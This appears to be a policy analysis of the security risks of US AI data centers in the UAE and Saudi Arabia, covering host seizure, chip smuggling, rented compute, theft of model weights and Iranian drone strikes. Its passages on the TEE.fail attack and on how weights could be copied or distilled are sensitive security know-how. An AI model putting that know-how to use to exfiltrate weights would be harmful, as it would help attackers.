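If OpenAI's best internal model were on the site, its weights could be worth more to the host than the chips. The simplest protection is to encrypt the weights on disk and keep the key in the United States. Servers in Abu Dhabi would request the key when they start, and after a seizure OpenAI would refuse to send it. But a model has to be decrypted to run, so a host that took over while the model was running might be able to copy the weights from memory.

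Hardware-protected computing, usually called confidential computing, is meant to close that gap. The chip sets aside a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read. Before sending the key, a server in the United States requests a signed report of the software the chip is running, a step called attestation. The chip signs the report with a secret the manufacturer built into it, so a new operator who had changed the software could not easily fake the report.

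Hardware protections for secret keys work better against a dishonest administrator than against a government with a laboratory and plenty of time. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory, to recover secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. This attack would be difficult on GB300 racks, which use Nvidia's own processor with memory mounted on the same module. But a state holding several hundred thousand chips would have enough to ruin many of them while looking for another attack.

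| Measure | Effect after a seizure | Available in deployed chips in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage, with keys held abroad | Stored weights become unreadable once the machines restart | Yes; it needs no special chip |
| Confidential computing | The new operator can't easily read the weights of a running model | Yes, in Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell generations, if the operator turns it on; Nvidia advertises protection across a whole rack only from the next generation, Vera Rubin |
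| Location checks | Could show that chips had left the site, but not that someone else was using them there | Partly; Nvidia has developed optional software |
| Remote shutdown | Stops the chips themselves | None publicly known in Nvidia's AI chips |

The limit on whole-rack protection matters because a model with trillions of weights has to be split across chips that constantly exchange data. Anyone who can read that traffic may be able to reconstruct part of what the chips are protecting. There is no public information about which of these measures OpenAI will use in Abu Dhabi.

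Remote shutdown is the only measure in the table that would deny the host the chips themselves. Engineers could design it in two ways. A chip could stop when it received a signed command, but a host could block the command by cutting the network cables. Or a chip could need a new digital license every few weeks and stop without one. Only this second design would be of much use against a state that controlled the site, because cutting the cables would also keep new licenses from arriving.

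Nvidia has opposed both. In August 2025, after Chinese regulators questioned it about possible back doors, the company denied that its chips had kill switches and argued that adding them would be a gift to hackers. Anyone who stole the signing key or blocked new licenses could disable data centers worldwide, including American ones.

A host would also object that Washington could use the switch in any dispute. The UAE has seen how quickly access can disappear. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it turned the models off for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost them without warning. A shutdown switch would give Washington the same power over hardware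 that the host had paid for.

One American proposal, War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025), recommends that chips in the Gulf report their location and activity, and that contracts automatically reduce a partner's computing quota if a banned company or person gains access. To Washington these controls look like a way to make exports safe, but they give Abu Dhabi a reason to keep looking for another supplier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that better engineering alone can't resolve such conflicts over privacy and sovereignty, and notes that some countries already object to controls on compute as a form of American dominance.

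Legal protection would be easier for a host to accept. CSIS points to Emirati and Saudi proposals for "digital embassies", and Just Security describes a version in which data stored in the Gulf would fall under American jurisdiction. That would settle in advance which country's courts could order OpenAI to hand something over, but it would do little to stop a seizure once police were in the building.

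### What did other takeovers prove worth?

Saudi Arabia's takeover of Aramco was the most profitable precedent and the least like a seizure. Four American companies owned Aramco, which produced nearly all the kingdom's oil. The Saudi government acquired 25 percent in 1973, raised its share to 60 percent in 1974 and completed the purchase in 1980. It paid compensation, kept the Americans on to help run the fields and continued selling them oil, so Aramco retained its skilled staff and its buyers. Investors valued Aramco at about $1.7 trillion when it listed its shares in 2019.

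A seven-year negotiation over a data center would outlast the useful life of its chips, whereas oil in the ground stays usable for decades. But a host can gain control and keep the expertise if it moves slowly and pays, as Saudi Arabia did with Aramco. Stargate UAE already resembles Aramco in 1980, since the host's company probably owns the main assets and Americans help run them under contract.

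Turkey took over American military installations much more abruptly in 1975. Congress had imposed an arms embargo after Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, and in July 1975 the House voted against easing it. Turkey then took control of more than 20 American sites and stopped their work, which included monitoring Soviet missile tests. It let the air base at Incirlik continue its NATO tasks.

The equipment was of little use to Turkey without the Americans. Turkey did gain bargaining power, but this took a long time to bring results. Congress eased the embargo within months but didn't end it until 1978, after which the sites reopened. The United States lost intelligence from the first day. If Abu Dhabi refused to supply a data center with electricity, the United States would again be hurt immediately while the host waited to benefit, but in a breakout three years would be far too long for either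 side.

Russia's retention of leased aircraft is the closest precedent for seizing the hardware. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western sanctions required leasing companies to end their contracts with Russian airlines. Russia passed a law allowing the airlines to register the planes at home, and more than 400 of them, worth about $10 billion, stayed in the country. Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts and support, but the airlines kept most of the fleet flying, mainly on domestic routes, by taking parts from grounded planes and buying others through intermediaries. Some airlines later paid settlements to the owners.

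There is therefore reason to doubt that a seized cluster would quickly stop for lack of spare parts. Russia's gain lasted because a ten-year-old airliner still carries as many passengers as it did when new. An old AI chip can also do the same work as before, but its owner's position in an AI race depends on what chips competitors have bought since.

American allies also interfere with foreign-owned companies, as the Dutch did with Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government used a law from the 1950s to gain the power to block Nexperia's decisions, citing fears that the company would move technology and production abroad. A week later, an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive and put nearly all its shares under a trustee's control.

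The Dutch government could stop Nexperia decisions that it considered dangerous, though it took neither the factories nor legal ownership. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which finished about 70 percent of the chips the company made in Europe, and carmakers began to run short. The Dutch government suspended its order on November 19. A host that took over an American data center would likewise control only the part inside its borders, and models, parts and new chips would still come from abroad. The case is weaker evidence that a European ally would act against an American owner, because the ally depends on the United States for defense.

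### Why would a Gulf state hold back?

In normal times, the UAE would lose far more than it gained by seizing a data center. Its $1.4 trillion investment pledge to the United States is about 37 times the estimated cost of the full Stargate UAE cluster. Emirati companies also own chips in the United States and shares in American AI companies. Washington could freeze such assets, as it and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022.

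The UAE also depends on the United States for protection against Iran. EnterpriseAM notes that the relationship includes American security commitments and military bases, which have become more important since the war began. Saudi Arabia has similar reasons for caution, and because its program is at an earlier stage, it would lose more future chips for each one it seized.

Access to American models is a newer reason not to seize a data center. In November 2026 the state oil company ADNOC agreed to use OpenAI's technology to plan oil production and coordinate its commercial work. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that ADNOC expects to prepare in hours plans that used to take months. OpenAI could withdraw that service the day after a seizure. If ADNOC achieves the gains it hopes for, losing OpenAI will do it more harm each year.

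These penalties are a much weaker deterrent once Washington has imposed them. Turkey and Russia both acted after the other side had cut them off, when they had less to lose. If the United States stopped selling chips to the UAE over some other dispute, it would give up one of its best ways to protect the chips already there. An American withdrawal from the Gulf would have a similar effect.

A belief that superintelligence is near would weaken these deterrents further. Losing next year's chips is a serious punishment only if next year's chips will matter. A government that expected the winner of the AI race to dominate it anyway might also see a frozen portfolio as a small loss. One reason Just Security gives for why a Gulf state might try to seize chips is that AI could become so important that the state felt it had to exercise more control. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy report that Sheikh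 Tahnoon of Abu Dhabi is said to be a "true believer" in the near-term arrival of AI that matches or exceeds people at every task. That may make him the official most likely to see a reason for seizure, but he also controls $1.5 trillion in sovereign wealth funds and so has an enormous amount to lose from one.

Even a host state that firmly believed in a breakout would have trouble winning the race with a single seized gigawatt, because the American laboratories would have several times as much compute, better models and most of the researchers. It would make more sense for the UAE to threaten to cut the power unless it got access to the finished system or some say over its use. A laboratory in the middle of a breakout might well agree, because it couldn't replace the site in time. The UAE might also want the breakout attempt stopped altogether if it feared that a rival would bomb the campus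 to prevent it.

Seizing the site would gain the host more if the laboratory's best unreleased model were there. A host that could copy the model would start close to the frontier of AI development, with a gigawatt of computing capacity to run it on. If the laboratory kept the model's weights in the United States and used Abu Dhabi only to serve customers, seizure would remain unlikely even in a crisis, though a quiet threat to seize the site would still be quite plausible.

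### Would a treaty ally be safer?

A treaty ally such as Norway would be a safer place for the chips. Private companies would own the Narvik site, the Norwegian constitution requires full compensation for expropriation, and the owners could challenge the government in independent courts. A takeover would probably also involve public debate, which would give the operator time to delete weights and move its work. In Abu Dhabi, a few people could make the decision in private, and one of them controls the building's owner.

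Norway could still interfere. Like most states, it has laws that allow requisition in wartime. Its government also showed that it is willing to decide which data centers deserve electricity when it announced plans in 2025 for a temporary ban on new ones that use large amounts of power to mine cryptocurrency. Brookings adds that even close allies may have the legal power to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. Fear of American control extends beyond the Gulf, because the shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026 also affected users in allied countries.

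European host states would also have less to seize. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than the New Carlisle site in Indiana. Losing the planned 230 MW in Norway would hurt an American laboratory much less than losing a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi.

A host state that is unlikely to seize a data center could still refuse to let it be used for a breakout. Norway would be less likely than the UAE to take the chips, but it might be more likely to forbid a breakout. Its government would have to answer to a parliament and a free press, and many voters might object to their country's electricity powering an American attempt to build superintelligence. Emirati leaders could approve a breakout quickly and in secret if Washington offered them a share of the result.

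## How could chips, computing time or models reach third parties?

China could benefit from American computing power in the Gulf without anyone seizing a data center. Someone could ship the chips onward, a Chinese company could rent time on them, or a spy could copy the weights of a model that runs there. Each would be a diversion if the recipient was not authorized. There is plenty of public evidence of chip smuggling and almost none of stolen weights, but a stolen model could help China far more in a race than smuggled chips.

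### Chips shipped onward

Someone who buys a smuggled chip can use it until it wears out, and neither the US government nor Nvidia can limit how it is used. But the buyer still has to find power, a fast network and engineers, and can't count on the manufacturer for repairs.

Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled into China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, Center for a New American Security, 2025) gives the best-known estimate, which is between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would supply a little over half as much computing power as the first phase of Stargate UAE.

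Prosecutions give a firmer minimum. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas from a Texas company and its owner over a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026, it charged three people with illegally sending American servers and AI technology to China. Prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion worth over about two years, and specifically allege that at least $510 million of it went to China within a few weeks. That would be about 8,500 to 13,000 chips, at $40,000 to $60,000 per chip including its share of the server. The Russian state agency Sputnik, summarizing an NBC report, gave the full $2.5 billion as the value of what was allegedly sent to China.

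These cases involve traders and intermediaries, and no chips are publicly known to have disappeared from a data center of 100 MW or more. Large sites are harder to steal from. A rack of 72 GB300s weighs more than a tonne and needs liquid cooling, and an American operator would notice within minutes that it had stopped working. The operator of a large site also has more to lose, because it needs Nvidia's next generation of chips, while a reseller can close down after a few shipments.

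But prosecutors mostly catch people whom American courts can reach. If a government decided to send chips to China from a site its own company ran, the case might never appear in court records. Small resellers are therefore the more likely source of everyday smuggling, while the main risk at a large Gulf site is a deliberate decision by the state or by the company that owns the chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seems to worry more about Southeast Asia than the Gulf. In November 2026, it named five countries with an "unacceptable risk of diversion", of which four were in Southeast Asia and the fifth was Brazil. But the Gulf's absence from the list is weak evidence that the risk there is lower, because most Gulf buyers already needed licenses.

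### Computing time rented from abroad

A Chinese company can rent chips by the hour over the internet. It uploads its data and code, the chips run the job, and if the job is a training run, the company downloads the finished weights. Customs inspections can't detect this because no hardware crosses a border.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) argues that rented computing time is easier to control than smuggled chips. The provider already records each customer's chip-hours for billing and can cut off a customer at any time, while a government can't recall an exported chip. The paper opposes a blanket ban on Chinese customers, partly because it would encourage China to build up its own computing industry. Cutting off a customer, however, doesn't recover a model that the customer has already trained and downloaded. The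 first phase of Stargate UAE could match the largest training run of 2025 in two to three months, so a provider that took that long to identify a customer might close the account only after the run had finished.

Chinese companies have rented computing power in Southeast Asia on a large scale. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips after Washington tightened its controls on China. Data centers there rented computing power to Chinese companies that couldn't lawfully buy the chips themselves.

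Whether this was legal is disputed. An October 2023 rule required a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now claims that the rule always covered data centers where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power, and it advises violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about these earlier deals "contestable." For several years, companies had good reason to think the practice was allowed, so its popularity is poor evidence of how many would break a clear ban.

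The November 2026 rule clarified the ban for computing above its threshold of roughly 750 H100 chips, and it also covers indirect help. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a license is required if a customer from another country uses the computing to train or supply models for a Chinese company. Konstantin Pilz, a semiconductor researcher, raised this concern in late 2024, when he told the AI news site Transformer that Gulf states could train models themselves and send them to China.

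The threshold still allows some serious model training. In a year, 750 H100s supply about 6.6 million chip-hours. That is more than twice the 2.8 million or so that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using on similar chips to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. But a training run as large as the largest of 2025 would take those chips about 60 years, assuming they reached 35 percent of their peak speed.

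BIS also exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, if the parties file a report. Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. BIS threatens to impose "future export restrictions" on those that continue without one, and these would keep them from getting their next generation of chips.

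### What happened to the license conditions?

The licenses for G42's first chips limited Chinese companies' remote use of them. Just Security points out that these limits no longer apply, because G42 has been able to receive chips without a license since July 2026. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the conditions of an old license stop binding the buyer once the same goods could go to that buyer without a license.

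The November rule replaces only part of what G42's licenses required. A license condition can forbid even one Chinese customer or require guards and regular reports. The new rule sets a threshold for the data center as a whole and has no physical security requirements. Below the threshold, Washington has to rely on older bans on particular end users, such as Chinese military bodies, and on G42's promises.

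The UAE government would also risk penalties if it tolerated evasion of the November rule. BIS plans to watch for countries that do, and the possible penalties include import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. The UAE could lose the favorable status it won in July, which would hurt many Emirati businesses besides G42.

### Copied model weights

A model's weights are computer files. Those of the Chinese model Kimi K3 take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary drives and would cross a 10-gigabit network connection in less than 40 minutes. A stolen chip would be missing from its slot and a rented one would appear on a bill, but copying the weights leaves the original files in place, so the owner might never find out.

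One copy of a finished model can be worth more than thousands of chips because it contains the result of the training run. A thousand stolen GB300s would take about 18 years to perform the 5 × 10^26 operations of the largest run of 2025, while someone who copied the model would have the result the same day and could start using it with one rack. The thief would also avoid paying for the failed experiments that preceded the final run, and could retrain the model to remove its restrictions on dangerous requests. But a copy doesn't include the training code, the data or the researchers' experience, and it falls behind once the developer releases a better model.

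No state is publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a leading American model, but weights have leaked in other ways. Meta shared its first LLaMA model with selected researchers in February 2023, and within about a week anyone could download it. In early 2024, an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. Both leaks came from outsiders who had received a copy from the developer. A laboratory that put a copy of its model in a building run by G42 would similarly be placing it with an outsider.

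Insiders are a danger in the United States too. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and software to benefit Chinese companies.

A competitor can also copy some of a model's ability by collecting its answers and training its own model on them. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to do this. The method works equally well whether the chips are in Texas or Abu Dhabi, so building data centers abroad doesn't cause this risk.

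Two of the experts who spoke to Transformer expected theft to be easier abroad. Yusuf Mahmood of RAND, a research institute, said companies would find it "significantly harder" to secure weights there, and Pilz said American intelligence agencies are less able to investigate and prevent theft outside the country. These are judgments, since nobody has measured the difference. A hacker in China can attack a network in Texas as well as one in Abu Dhabi, but a data center's location affects who has physical access to the machines and who vets the guards and technicians.

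*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, is the most detailed public standard. It defines five security levels by the attacker a developer wants to stop. Level 3 protects against criminal groups and insiders, level 4 against routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 against those states' highest-priority operations. A model that might win a race to superintelligence would be a high-priority target.

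For such attackers, RAND recommends running the most sensitive work on completely isolated networks and developing hardware that lets users query a model without exposing its weights. It also recommends physically limiting how fast data can leave. If a site could send out only one megabyte per second, copying 2.8 terabytes would take 32 days, which would give defenders time to notice. A data center serving millions of customers has to send out far more than that. Serving customers is the safest commercial use of a foreign site, but it therefore conflicts with one of the strongest protections for the weights stored there.

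The RAND measures also assume that the defender controls the building. In Abu Dhabi, a G42 company is developing the buildings, and the local police answer to the Emirati government. Encryption and hardware protection would make copying harder, but they wouldn't give OpenAI the control over physical access that it could have in the United States. No published standard shows how to reach level 5 on a site where another state has physical access.

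### G42's record with China

G42 once had extensive ties to China, including its use of Huawei equipment and an investment in ByteDance. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that American intelligence agencies had warned about G42's work with Huawei and other Chinese companies and feared that American technology could pass through the company to Beijing.

The most serious allegation is that the Emirati company G42 has already transferred advanced American semiconductors to China. American Security Project's *The United States’ Precarious AI Strategy in the Middle East* refers to 2022 reports of such transfers, including some chips that allegedly helped improve Chinese missiles. The underlying intelligence isn't public, so outsiders can't check it. Washington never put G42 on the Entity List, but that does little to clear the company, because blacklisting a firm controlled by the UAE's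 national security adviser would have caused a diplomatic crisis.

G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company couldn't work with both the United States and China and would phase out Chinese hardware. A month later Mike Gallagher, the chairman of the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider restrictions on G42, which denied his allegations. G42 then sold its Chinese investments, though its ByteDance stake went to another firm linked to Sheikh Tahnoon. G42 also promised not to do business with companies on American export control lists, according to Transformer.

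Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies signed a security agreement that the American and Emirati governments supported. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its commitments. He also said that Microsoft was considering a separate, restricted area within the data center for chips and model weights.

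Unlike a license condition, a contract like this doesn't lapse when Washington drops a license requirement. But the text is not public, and it probably covers Microsoft's own technology rather than the chips G42 buys for OpenAI. Microsoft is also an investor in G42, which gives it a reason to enforce the contract quietly or not at all.

Just Security reports that in the months before the July 2026 rule, the State Department hinted at concerns about sending sensitive technology to the UAE, perhaps because of G42's reported ties to Huawei, and members of Congress repeated intelligence warnings about the UAE's wider relationship with China.

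The UAE maintains that it can keep the technology safe. When the United States and the UAE announced the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025, the White House said the UAE had committed to strict measures against diversion. Georgia Adamson of CSIS, who had visited a data center in the UAE, told The Cipher Brief that month that its controls were robust in many ways, and that many of these data centers bar Chinese nationals from entering. A visit can confirm how a data center controls entry, but not who uses its computers remotely.

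The known allegations about chip transfers predate G42's break with its Chinese partners, and there is no public evidence that it has diverted American chips since. G42 may have to apply to keep its approved status after April 2027. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) explains that BIS weighs a company's compliance capabilities and track record when deciding on such applications.

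### Is Saudi Arabia a greater risk?

Humain faces no allegation comparable to the one against G42, and it has pledged to divest from China to win American trust, according to American Security Project. But it was founded only in 2025, so other Saudi institutions' ties to China are more informative than its own short record. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023, and a venture fund belonging to the state oil company Aramco invested in the Chinese AI developer Zhipu in 2024. The US government added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025.

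Chinese companies still have a larger visible role in Saudi Arabia's computing industry than at G42. Engineers and suppliers who work for both Humain and a Chinese data center in Riyadh would create more opportunities for leaks, although the data center itself doesn't give anyone access to Humain's chips. China is the largest trading partner of both Saudi Arabia and the UAE, so neither government will want to cut ties with it completely.

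Washington has tighter legal control over exports to Saudi Arabia than to the UAE, though the UAE has made the clearer break with Chinese technology. Humain needs a license for each purchase, so BIS can attach conditions to each shipment and refuse the next one if Humain breaks them.

### Inspections and customer checks

Inspections work best for detecting missing chips. The first phase of Stargate UAE would have about 970 to 1,400 racks, and inspectors could compare a sample of the chips' serial numbers with shipping records in a day or two, provided they also accounted for chips sent away for repair. Finding the same number of chips spread among hundreds of small customers would take far longer.

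BIS has few people to do either job. The American Security Project reports that the agency laid off staff in 2025 and lost $20 million of its budget. The group urges Congress to approve a requested increase from $171 million to $303 million. Even the larger budget would be well below the $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors say went to China in a few weeks.

Customer checks, which banks developed to detect money laundering, are the main safeguard for rented computing. A provider verifies who the customer is and who owns it, watches for unusual use, and reports suspicious cases. The November rule requires chip sellers to ask foreign data centers for information about these checks, including whether anyone in China indirectly owns or controls a customer. Identifying the real customer is the difficult part. Janet Egan, who wrote the 2023 proposal with Heim, told The Cipher Brief that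 many AI chips made by TSMC had reached Huawei through a shell company because the chipmaker had not looked closely enough at its buyer.

She also warned that checks become much harder to enforce once another country carries them out. They should be easier to enforce at Stargate UAE, because OpenAI and Oracle plan to operate it and OpenAI would probably use most of the chips itself. At a site where G42 rents computing to many customers, BIS would have to trust G42's records or audit them.

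### Can a chip prove where it is?

A chip can prove that it is near a trusted server by answering a message quickly. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the message has to make the trip twice:

maximum distance in kilometers = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip answers a server in Abu Dhabi within 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 500 kilometers away. An answer from the nearest part of China, more than 2,300 kilometers away, would take at least 23 milliseconds. The answer must carry a cryptographic signature that only the right chip can produce. Otherwise, another machine nearby could reply in its place.

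Whether manufacturers could do this was disputed for most of 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of a bill to require tracking, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment.

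On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software sends data from the servers to Nvidia so that a customer can show American auditors which chips it has and where they are. It also confirms cryptographically that Blackwell and Vera Rubin components are genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

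TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as the first phase of Stargate UAE alone could hold. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, but it hasn't disclosed penalties for customers who refuse. Core42 would probably count as a foreign neocloud, but OpenAI and Oracle would not, so the requirement might not apply to chips those two companies import into Abu Dhabi themselves.

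Congress may soon turn some of this into law. In early December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to include three export control bills in the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Two of them, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, deal directly with diversion. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a separate bill that would give the November rule a firmer legal basis.

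| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad | Cleared for the defense bill; not yet law |
| AI Overwatch Act | Blocks sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limits Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad | Cleared for the defense bill; not yet law |
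| Remote Access Security Act | Gives the Commerce Department explicit authority over rented computing | Proposed; not among the three bills cleared |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Lets customers prove the location and identity of their chips | Nvidia has announced the requirement for foreign neoclouds but no deadline |

The Chip Security Act might require much less than its supporters suggest. Newsroom America reports that the draft would allow inspections or a company's own statements instead of location signals. A signed statement from G42, for example, would add little to what the US government already has.

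Location checks also can't show who is using a chip, so a GB300 in Abu Dhabi could be training a model for a company in Beijing even if every location report were correct. None of the four measures protects model weights.

### Could diversion change who is able to break out?

Smuggling from the Gulf would probably weaken export controls only slightly. To match the full gigawatt planned for Stargate UAE, China would need 350,000 to 500,000 GB300s, or 4,900 to 6,900 racks, and a theft of that size would be impossible to hide. If 5 percent of the first phase's chips were lost, that would be 3,500 to 5,000 chips, and repeating the largest training run of 2025 on them would take about four years or more. In Gan's economic model, a country that increased its research compute by 10 percent through smuggling would speed up its research by only about 5 percent.

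Chip smuggling from all sources is a bigger problem, since 140,000 chips a year would soon become a significant supply for China, which can't make enough of its own. Smuggling may also become more tempting because Nvidia has stopped selling China the H200s that Washington had licensed. But most of the evidence concerns Southeast Asia, so even perfect security in Abu Dhabi would do little to stop it.

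Renting could provide much more computing at once. If G42 let a Chinese company use all 35,000 of the chips in its first approval, the company could match the largest training run of 2025 in about six months. A deal that large would be hard to conceal from Nvidia and American intelligence, and Washington could respond by cutting off G42's chip supply. It would also require the Emirati leadership to side with China, or at least to tolerate the deal. Smaller deals would be easier to hide, but they would add little to the computing that China's largest AI companies already have.

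Stolen weights could shift breakout potential between states. Because better models speed up AI research, a copy of an American model would immediately help a Chinese laboratory that had been behind. China already has enough chips to run many copies, even if it has far fewer than the United States. The American laboratory could use its larger stock of compute to pull ahead again if it had time, but a theft near the end of a breakout might leave it very little.

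How much China could gain from a theft in Abu Dhabi depends mainly on which models the laboratory keeps there. If the laboratory uses the site only to serve customers, a thief would get a model that is already on sale and whose abilities Chinese competitors can partly copy from its answers. If it also runs its research agents there, the thief could get the best model the United States has.

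## Is a data center abroad easier to attack than one in the United States?

A data center in the Gulf is much easier to hit with drones and missiles than one in the United States, and Iran has already hit two. Location matters far less to hackers, who can reach either site over the internet. It is harder to tell whether an attacker would suffer less for striking a site abroad, because Iran was already at war with the United States when it struck the two in the Gulf.

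### What did Iran hit in 2026?

Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE before sunrise on March 1, 2026, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defense institute RUSI. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning. Amazon at first said only that "objects" had struck a site in the UAE, causing sparks and a fire. The Hindustan Times article *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* reports that emergency crews then switched off the site's power and its generators. The next day Amazon confirmed that drones were responsible. The strikes had damaged the buildings and cut off power, and water used to fight the fires had caused more damage in some places.

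Accounts differ on whether the Bahrain site was hit directly. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) counts it among three data centers struck by drones or missiles, while RUSI blames debris from a nearby strike. Amazon said a drone landed nearby, in a statement quoted in *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026). Amazon is probably right, since it had staff at the site and had already admitted two direct hits in the UAE.

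Amazon divides each cloud region into at least three zones, all within 100 kilometers of each other, so that one can quickly take over from another after a fire or a power cut. It hadn't planned for an attack on several zones at once, and they were close enough together for Iran's March strikes to disable two of the three in the UAE on the same morning (Christian 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). Three large Emirati banks and the ride-hailing company Careem had outages. Some customers couldn't lawfully restore their systems abroad because local rules required them to keep their data in the country.

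More attacks followed, although some are better documented than others.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Drones hit two data centers in the UAE and damage one in Bahrain | Amazon confirmed it |
| March 23 | Drone activity disrupts the Bahrain region again | Amazon confirmed the disruption but not the extent of the damage |
| April | A second zone in Bahrain fails and the whole region becomes unavailable | Amazon confirmed it; Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed a strike on an Amazon building, probably the same event |
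| July 21 | The Revolutionary Guard announces that cruise missiles have completely destroyed Amazon's Bahrain site | Iran's claim only |

The July strike came after a ceasefire agreed in June collapsed within days. Iran presented the strike as revenge for an American attack on its unfinished Darkhovin nuclear plant, according to Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026). Just Security reported the strike as fact, but Bahrain had not confirmed it when the first reports appeared, and in its next update Amazon attributed the loss of the region to the damage in March and April. By the time of the reported strike, the site had already been out of service for about three months.

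In that update, on September 15, Amazon announced that it could not restore access to the Bahrain region or to one of its three zones in the UAE, and was still working on the other two. It had tried every way of recovering the data that customers in Bahrain had not moved out in time, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Amazon plans its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, so that outage will probably last at least eight months.

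An AI laboratory could lose even more from such an attack. Amazon's customers could move to other regions, but a laboratory in the middle of a breakout would have no spare capacity to move to, and a six-month outage might outlast the breakout. The attack would also be cheap. By Epoch AI's estimate for Stargate UAE, a 100 MW building full of chips costs about $3.8 billion, while most estimates put the cost of a Shahed drone at $20,000 to $50,000. One drone wouldn't destroy every chip, but it could start a fire or stop the cooling.

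### Why did Iran attack cloud data centers?

Iran's Fars news agency wrote that the attack on the Bahrain site was deliberate and meant to "identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Amazon does work for the US military, which has run Anthropic's model Claude on AWS for some intelligence tasks, according to Kahn. But nobody has shown that the damaged sites did any of this work. It is also odd that Fars singled out the Bahrain site, the only one of the three that the drones did not hit directly.

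RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran deliberately targeted the sites in the UAE, but highly unlikely that it knew whether the American or Israeli military used them. Cloud companies don't publish which customers use which building, and they can move a customer's work to another country. RUSI suggests that Iran also wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, hurt American technology shares, use up scarce air defense missiles and disrupt daily life. These motives explain the attacks better than a wish to disrupt military computing does, because they don't depend on what the computers were doing.

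The attacks haven't deterred the largest investors. In September Microsoft promised to spend more than $10 billion on AI infrastructure in the Middle East by 2030, according to *伊朗警告* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

### The threats against AI sites

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target. It included a map of the site captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location wasn't publicly known, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack. There is no public report that Iran has hit Stargate UAE.

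In October Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, made a broader threat, telling Iranian state television that many cables, data centers and AI facilities in the region would be destroyed if the war resumed. He said they were not yet on Iran's list of targets, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran threatens to strike US technology infrastructure*. That is hard to reconcile with the events of March, when Iran struck Amazon and the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a Revolutionary Guard target list that included Microsoft, Oracle and Nvidia. Rezaei may have meant the new AI sites in particular, but the largest of those had already been threatened in the video.

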